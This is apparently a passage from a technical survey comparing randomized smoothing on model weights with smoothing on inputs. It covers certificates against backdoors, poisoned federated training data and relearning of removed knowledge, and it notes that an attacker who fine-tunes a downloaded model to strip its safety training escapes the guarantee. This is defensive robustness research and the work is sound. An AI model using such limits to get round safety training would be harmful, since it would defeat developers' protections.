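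This certificate also covers only noisy copies of the model. A company that serves its own model could add noise to the weights before answering. Someone who downloads the model and fine-tunes it to remove its safety training would run it without noise, so the guarantee would not apply.

The theorem could in principle also address relearning, where fine-tuning restores knowledge that a developer has tried to remove. If noisy copies of the cleaned model score at most 10% on questions about that knowledge, they score at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.1) + ‖δ‖/σ) after the weights change by δ. At σ = 0.003, this bound reaches 50% at the same distance of 0.0038. The guarantee would have the same two weaknesses, because real fine-tuning moves the weights much further and an attacker would run the model without the noise.

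Training with weight noise may protect a language model better in practice than the certificate can prove. Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 127 million weights, computing each gradient at noisy weights (σ = 0.01) and using it to update the original weights. When they fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, it lost less of its earlier ability than models trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser, or with two other methods meant to make networks less sensitive to changes in their weights.

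One hypothesis is that the damage from random noise is an upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning, meaning fine-tuning on data similar to the original training data. This does not extend to all well-meant fine-tuning. When Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on a general set of instructions that differed from its original training data, moving its weights in the fine-tuning direction did more harm than moving them the same distance in a random direction. The experiment with noisy training also used a model tens of times smaller than Qwen2.5-7B, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work at that size.

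*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defends a language model against backdoors by smoothing its weights, which is a heuristic step, and then certifying its answers against changes to the input text. The certificate assumes that the smoothed model answers normal inputs as a clean model would. Smoothing the weights may well weaken a backdoor, but the certificate does not measure any distance in weight space.

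## Noise on the weights compared with noise on the input

For a two-class linear classifier, smoothing gives the exact distance to the nearest change of answer, whether the noise is on the weights or on the input. The answer depends only on the sign of w·x, and the two vectors enter that product in the same way. The certified radius is

|w·x| / ‖x‖ in the weights, and |w·x| / ‖w‖ in the test input.

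With w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), the dot product is 10, and the lengths are 5 for w and 2.24 for x. Dividing the product by the length of x gives a radius of 4.47 in the weights, and dividing it by the length of w gives a radius of 2 in the input. The weight radius grows with the scale of the weights and the input radius does not, so the larger number does not mean that the classifier is safer against changed weights. The two radii are equal in relative terms, since each is 89% of the length of the vector that changes.

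Each certificate covers changes only to whichever of the weights or the input had noise added. Suppose one person changes the weights w to (1, 3), a distance of 2.24, and another changes the input x to (1.4, −0.5), a distance of 1.62. The certificates guarantee that neither change alone alters the answer, but the two together reverse it, because the product of w and x falls from 10 to −0.1.

An operator who expects both attacks can add noise to both arguments, with levels σ_w and σ_x. The rule for layers with different noise levels still holds if the input counts as one more layer, so the certificate covers every pair of changes with

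‖δ_w‖²/σ_w² + ‖δ_x‖²/σ_x² < ¼ (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))².

With σ_w = 0.01, σ_x = 0.25 and 10,000 unanimous votes, the certificate allows a change of 0.032 in the weights alone, 0.80 in the input alone, or 0.02 in the weights and 0.62 in the input together. But the copies have to agree under both kinds of noise, which is harder than agreeing under one.

### When a weight certificate also covers the input

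Weight noise sometimes also protects against changed inputs, because the first layer multiplies the weights by the input. Let W be the matrix of first-layer weights in a fully connected network, with one row for each unit. The layer computes Wx without noise and Wx + Ex when noise E is added to the weights. As in the linear classifier, each entry of Ex is Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖x‖. The entries are independent because each unit has its own weights. If x enters the network nowhere else, the votes depend on x only through the vector Wx and the length ‖x‖.

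Now replace x by x + δ, and suppose the length stays the same. The noise at the units keeps its size, while its centre moves by Wδ. A weight change D with the old input would move the centre by Dx. If Dx = Wδ, the noisy copies therefore vote in exactly the same proportions in both cases. For a single unit, the shortest weight change that achieves this points along x, and its length is the required shift divided by ‖x‖. Over all units, the shortest D has length ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖. A certificate with radius R in the weights thus covers every input change with

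‖x + δ‖ = ‖x‖ and ‖Wδ‖ < R‖x‖.

Let s be the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Any δ of unchanged length that is shorter than R‖x‖/s meets the second condition. In the linear example, this limit is 4.47 × 2.24 / 5 = 2, which equals the input radius.

For the MNIST logistic regression in the federated experiments, suppose σ = 0.01, a digit has length 9.4 and the weights have total length 3, so s is at most 3. With the exact binomial bound, a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies certifies a weight change of 0.0246. This converts to an input radius of at least 0.077, which allows one pixel to change by about 20 of 255 brightness levels. This input guarantee is a by-product of smoothing the weights, and it is small compared with the radius of 0.62 that input smoothing at σ = 0.25 would certify for an equally unanimous vote.

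If the length of the input changes too, the noise at the units becomes wider or narrower, and the half-space proof does not apply to clouds of different shapes. The KL certificate has no such restriction. With k units and r = ‖x + δ‖/‖x‖, the divergence is

½ [ k (r² − 1 − log r²) + ‖Wδ‖² / (σ²‖x‖²) ].

The logistic regression has only ten units, so the first term has little effect, and the same unanimous vote certifies the prediction against any input change shorter than about 0.059. In a layer of 1,000 units, a 4% change in length would use up the whole allowance by itself.

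Rescaling every input to the same length would remove this problem, but *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) points out that this is uncommon in deep learning because it would erase information about the input's overall size.

The conversion fails for convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, and a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions. Changing 27 weights generally cannot reproduce the shifts that an input change causes at all 1,024 positions. For example, altering one pixel affects only the outputs around it, whereas altering the filter affects outputs across the whole image. Because every position shares the same noisy filter, the noise at two positions is also correlated, and the correlation depends on how similar the two patches of the image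 are. An input change can therefore alter these correlations even when ‖x‖ stays fixed.

A change to a layer's weights cannot generally be converted into an equivalent change to its input. If the layer has more units than inputs, changing the weights can produce outputs that no change to the input can. Input smoothing also adds noise ε that reaches the units as Wε, where W is the weight matrix, so changing W also changes the distribution of that noise.

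Researchers who study flat minima have used the same algebra for very small changes. A minimum is flat if the training loss hardly rises when the weights move. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) starts from the fact that the first layer uses the input only in the product Wx, and links a network's sensitivity to its weights with its sensitivity to its inputs. In *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, the link takes the form

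‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖/‖x‖) ‖∇_W f‖,

where ∇ₓf and ∇_W f are the gradients of the network's output with respect to the input and the first-layer weights. The factor ‖W‖/‖x‖ is the same one that converts the radii. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) proves a version that first removes the rescalings that change the weights but not the function. Its theorem requires every training input to have a length above zero, and the certificate shows why. When the image is entirely black, noise on the first-layer weights never reaches the units, so the vote cannot protect nearby images.

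*Generalisation in fully-connected neural networks for time series forecasting* (2019) calls stability to input noise "equivalent" to noise resistance in the first-layer weights. This claim is too strong for certificates, given the conditions on the architecture and input length. The gradient results also concern small changes around a point and do not certify a radius.

A certificate for noise inside the network can cover convolutional layers too, if the layers before the noise cannot amplify a change in the input much. In *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) split a network into an encoder and a classifier and add Gaussian noise to the encoder's output. If the encoder stretches distances by at most a factor L, a certified radius of R at the noisy layer guarantees a radius of R/L at the input. They build the encoder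 from layers that make L equal to 1, so the input radius is also R.

Noise added at the inner layer has the advantage of a fixed size, whereas the effect of noise on that layer's weights would grow with the length of the vector entering the layer.

### Random weights, certified inputs

A certificate against changed inputs can also cover a network whose weights are random for other reasons, such as a Bayesian network with a posterior over its weights. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define two kinds of guarantee for a set T of possible inputs:

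- Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a single network drawn from the posterior gives a safe output for every input in T.
- Decision robustness holds if the decision based on the average of all the networks is safe for every input in T.

Probabilistic robustness and decision robustness can give different results. Suppose the posterior contains three equally likely networks, each fully confident in its answers and each wrong on a separate part of T. The probabilistic robustness is zero because no network is correct on all of T. But wherever one network is wrong, the other two are right, so the average decision never changes. Decision robustness is closer to what a smoothed classifier provides, except that decision robustness averages probabilities instead of counting votes.

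To compute a bound, Wicker and colleagues draw networks from the posterior and put a box around each, allowing every weight to vary within an interval. They pass the weight and input intervals through the network together, layer by layer, tracking the smallest and largest values each unit could take. If every possible output is safe, the box's posterior probability counts towards the lower bound on probabilistic robustness. For decision robustness, they divide the weight space into pieces and average the worst outputs over them. Unlike bounds from sampled votes, these bounds have no failure probability.

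For a photograph of a speed limit sign, the certified average probability of the right class is at least 0.81 even if every pixel value changes by up to 2 of 255 levels. The network is also certified to remain uncertain about a nonsense sign under changes of the same size.

The method took under a second on small networks of about 5,000 weights. With training designed to resist attacks, it also gave useful certificates for convolutional networks of 471,000 weights on traffic signs from two classes. It would be difficult to scale to the networks that smoothing can handle. A single box containing 90% of the noisy copies of a 471,000-weight network must let each weight move by about 5.2σ in either direction. The bounds must hold even if all the weights move that far in the most damaging combination, which random noise would almost never produce.

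The random weights can also stay inside the base classifier while input noise provides the certificate. Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* for predictors that output numbers, including Bayesian networks. They measure how often an output falls in a given region when both the weights and the input are random, then apply the usual half-space bound to the input noise. This is valid because the probabilities describe one fixed function of the noisy input.

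The main problem in one paper was how to combine the outputs. A car at a junction may turn or wait, and averaging the two predicted paths gives a path that no driver would take. The paper's method smooths each group of similar predictions separately, which reduced collisions in a simulated flying task by 90% compared with the best earlier smoothing method.

Randomness can also frustrate an attacker without any worst-case guarantee. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, study an attacker who calculates an input change from one random sample of networks, while the defender answers with another. For a linear classifier, the attack succeeds only if it is longer than

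margin / (gradient length × cos θ),

where the margin and gradient belong to the defender's sample, and θ is the angle between the attack and the direction that would damage this sample most. At an angle of 60 degrees, the attack has to be twice as long as one aimed perfectly. Attackers who average over more networks aim better, which matches the known result that larger samples make attacks stronger.

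Däubener and Fischer note that their results do not directly apply to the majority votes used in smoothing. The geometry still suggests why a fixed set of noisy copies needs to stay secret. An attacker who obtains the set can compute the attack on the same copies that will vote, which avoids the mismatch in gradient direction that would otherwise weaken it.

### What the votes cost

Xie and colleagues point out that, for m inputs and M votes on each, weight smoothing needs M draws of noise while input smoothing needs m·M. Both methods still require m·M runs of the network, or ten million for 10,000 images and 1,000 votes on each, so the saving is only in drawing the noise.

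A draw of weight noise is also much bigger than a draw of input noise, with about 11 million random numbers for a ResNet-18 compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Weight smoothing therefore needs fewer random numbers only if the operator tests more than about 3,600 images. In any case, generating a few thousand random numbers takes little time compared with running the network.

Input smoothing needs less memory than weight smoothing because it keeps only one set of weights. It can also process a thousand noisy versions of an image as a batch, which graphics processors do efficiently. Storing a thousand noisy copies of a ResNet-18 in 32-bit numbers would take 44 gigabytes, and a thousand copies of a model with seven billion weights would take 14 terabytes at 16 bits. The operator can instead store the random seeds and recreate each copy when needed.

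For a large set of test images, the operator can create one noisy copy of the weights, run all the images through it in big batches, record the votes, discard the copy and repeat with the next. Generating the noise then adds little computation per image, so the speed should be close to that of input smoothing. But a service that receives one image at a time has to load or recreate all thousand copies for each answer.

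In a fully connected network, weight noise adds Gaussian noise to each unit, with standard deviation σ times the length of the layer's input. The operator can therefore draw one number per unit, layer by layer, instead of one per weight. The votes on a given input keep the same distribution, and a whole batch can share one set of weights. Each input also gets fresh noise, so the errors on different inputs become independent. Drawing noise independently for each unit does not work in a convolutional layer, because the shared filter makes the noise at different positions correlated.

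Both methods spend most of their computation on running the classifier many times. Tight bounds for input smoothing typically take 10,000 to 100,000 runs per input, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026). In the tests for *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, ordinary input smoothing with 10,000 runs took 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a fast graphics card. At that rate, certifying all 10,000 test images would take about 39 hours.

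Several groups have tried to reduce the computation time of input smoothing. Zeng and colleagues run the encoder once per image and repeat only the later layers. On CIFAR-10, this cut the time from about 12 seconds to 8, while performance fell by 5.9% at σ = 0.25 and by 1.5% at σ = 1.

Lin and colleagues estimate the effect of the noise from a single run, and report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. Their calculation treats most of the network as linear around the image, which they justify for small noise. But at σ = 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14, which is not small. Their statistical bound applies to the approximate model of the votes, so the certificate is only as reliable as that approximation.

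*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* gives up the guarantee for each input instead. Its method calibrates a quick test on sample data so that, on average, at most a chosen fraction of future inputs pass the test even though an attack has changed their answer. On ImageNet, with this fraction set at 5%, 56% of images passed the test at a radius of 0.14, compared with 70% for full smoothing. The method needed 51 runs per image, 50 of which were used only to choose the answer, while full smoothing needed 2,000.

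### How far input smoothing has come

Researchers have spent years improving input smoothing on standard tasks. The strongest results in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* use an approach from Carlini and colleagues, in which a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) cleans each noisy image before a large classifier labels it. The tables give certified accuracy in percent at several radii in the test input, with 10,000 votes and α = 0.001. In the bottom row of each table, a second smoothed model chooses σ for each image, and the classifier is retrained to match.

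| CIFAR-10 | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| σ chosen for each image | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 6.7 |

| ImageNet | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
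| σ chosen for each image | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

On ImageNet, the certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 has risen from 49% in 2019 to 64%. The zeros result from the vote count, since even 10,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most 3.2σ. Choosing σ for each image gives one system that works at both small and large radii, but a fixed σ still does better at many individual radii. On ImageNet, σ = 0.5 does best at every radius up to 1.5.

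Another line of work gives each pixel its own noise level. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) reports gains in certified accuracy of up to 183% at large radii. As with weight noise set by layer, the certified region extends further in directions with more noise, but the radius of the largest ordinary ball inside it depends on the smallest noise level.

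Weight smoothing seems to have no comparable figures for ordinary classification on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Its classification results are for logistic regression, and its deep-network certificates cover watermarks or average scores.

Weight smoothing also cannot simply reuse the denoising step from input smoothing. An image denoiser learns what images in general look like, but a denoiser that learned one network's weights could restore them from any noisy copy, and the vote would be unanimous. The certificate would be true but useless, because the system would replace a suspect network's weights with the original ones before testing them. A useful denoiser would have to preserve the differences between networks that the test is meant to examine.

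No published experiment seems to have compared the two kinds of noise on the same network against the same attack. Such comparisons are rare even among defences for inputs. Cullen and colleagues note that the main competition for verifying neural networks, which provides common code and computing conditions, covers interval-based methods but not smoothing.

The closest evidence comes from training methods that provide no certificates. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) compares training against the worst small change to the weights with training against the worst small change to the images. It explains why the weight method also makes networks more robust to altered images by starting with a linear layer, where both changes shift the output. Weight changes do not alter the training images, which the paper gives as a reason ordinary accuracy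 falls less. This suggests that weight noise might help against input attacks with less loss of accuracy, but it provides little information about certified radii.

### Whether a certificate makes a system secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that larger radii would not settle whether certification provides security, because an attacked image can also receive a certificate. If someone has already moved a picture of a dog well into the region that the classifier labels "cat", the vote may certify "cat" with a large radius. The user cannot tell from the certificate whether an attack has already happened. They add that certificates can help attackers by revealing where to search, so only trusted users should see them.

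They also consider two objections. The first is that any provable improvement is still an improvement, even if it falls short of complete security. They reply that the word "guarantee" is likely to make users complacent and divert effort from other protection. The second is that certification is still a research tool for specialists, who can be expected to know its limits. They reply that managers and customers may not know those limits, and that the risk of misunderstanding will grow as the tools spread.

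*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* takes a more favourable view of what a user can learn from a certificate. Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most 0.5, and the image that arrives has a certified radius above 0.5. The original image lies within that radius, so the classifier would have given it the same answer, and any attack has had no effect. Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning when the attacker's limit is known, so the disagreement is largely about whether a user can ever know it. Usually nobody can enforce a limit on images from strangers.

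A federated server can limit how much each client changes the weights by shortening every client's update. This is probably the strongest reason to prefer noise on the weights in federated learning. The owner of a stolen model can't enforce such a limit, because a thief can change the weights as much as they like.

### Other votes against poisoned data

Two other defences against poisoned training data also take a vote, but among separately trained models. *RAB* trains each model on its own noisy version of the data and treats the whole training set as one long vector. If an attacker adds a pattern δ to q training inputs, this vector moves by √q‖δ‖, and the answer is safe as long as that distance is below the certified radius.

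In the MNIST attack on the federated system, the attacker poisoned 150 of its 3,000 images (5%). A unanimous vote of 1,000 models would certify a total change of 2.46σ, which allows a pattern of length 0.20σ on each poisoned image. The loss need not be convex, because training is treated as part of the base classifier and the certificate holds however training responds to the data.

*RAB* requires 1,000 training runs, although, as Xie and colleagues note, the same models then serve every test input. It is also poorly suited to federated learning. The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot add the noise itself, and no small change to the data can describe an attack that scales up an update.

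Cao and colleagues' 2021 method for federated learning trains many shared models, each with a small random group of clients, and lets the models vote. The guarantee comes from counting how many models could include a malicious client. If 20 of 1,000 clients are malicious and each model uses ten clients, about 82% of the models include no malicious client, so the attackers can influence at most about 18% of the votes. Ignoring sampling error, a class that leads by more than 37 percentage points wins whatever the malicious clients do.

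This guarantee holds for any pattern, false labels, scaling and number of attack rounds, and it works for deep networks. Xie and colleagues object that it requires hundreds of federated models and certifies only against whole clients, whereas CRFL can describe smaller changes to features or examples. Each model also learns from only a few clients' data, which may reduce its accuracy. If the clients can do the extra training, the counting argument protects much more broadly than CRFL, whose proof needs a convex loss and known limits on the attack.

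The table sets these methods side by side for m test inputs and M votes on each.

| Method | What is random | What the certificate covers | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight smoothing | Weights after training | Changes to the weights | Same architecture, fixed σ | One training run, m·M network runs |
| CRFL | Weights during and after training | A pattern in some training inputs | Convex, smooth loss and known limits on the attack | One federated training run, m·M network runs |
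| Input smoothing | Test input | Changes to the test input | Fixed weights, σ constant within the radius | One training run, m·M network runs |
| Smoothing at an inner layer | Values inside the network | Changes to the test input | Known limit on how far the encoder stretches distances | One training run, m encoder runs, m·M runs of the later layers |
| Interval bounds for Bayesian networks | Weights drawn from a posterior | All inputs in a stated region | Access to the weights, fairly small network | Interval calculations for many boxes of weights, repeated for each input |
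| *RAB* | Training data and test input | Changes to training and test inputs | Access to all the training data | M training runs, m·M network runs |
| Ensemble of federated models | Which clients train each model | Any behaviour by a limited number of clients | Enough honest clients | Hundreds of federated training runs, one run of each model per input |
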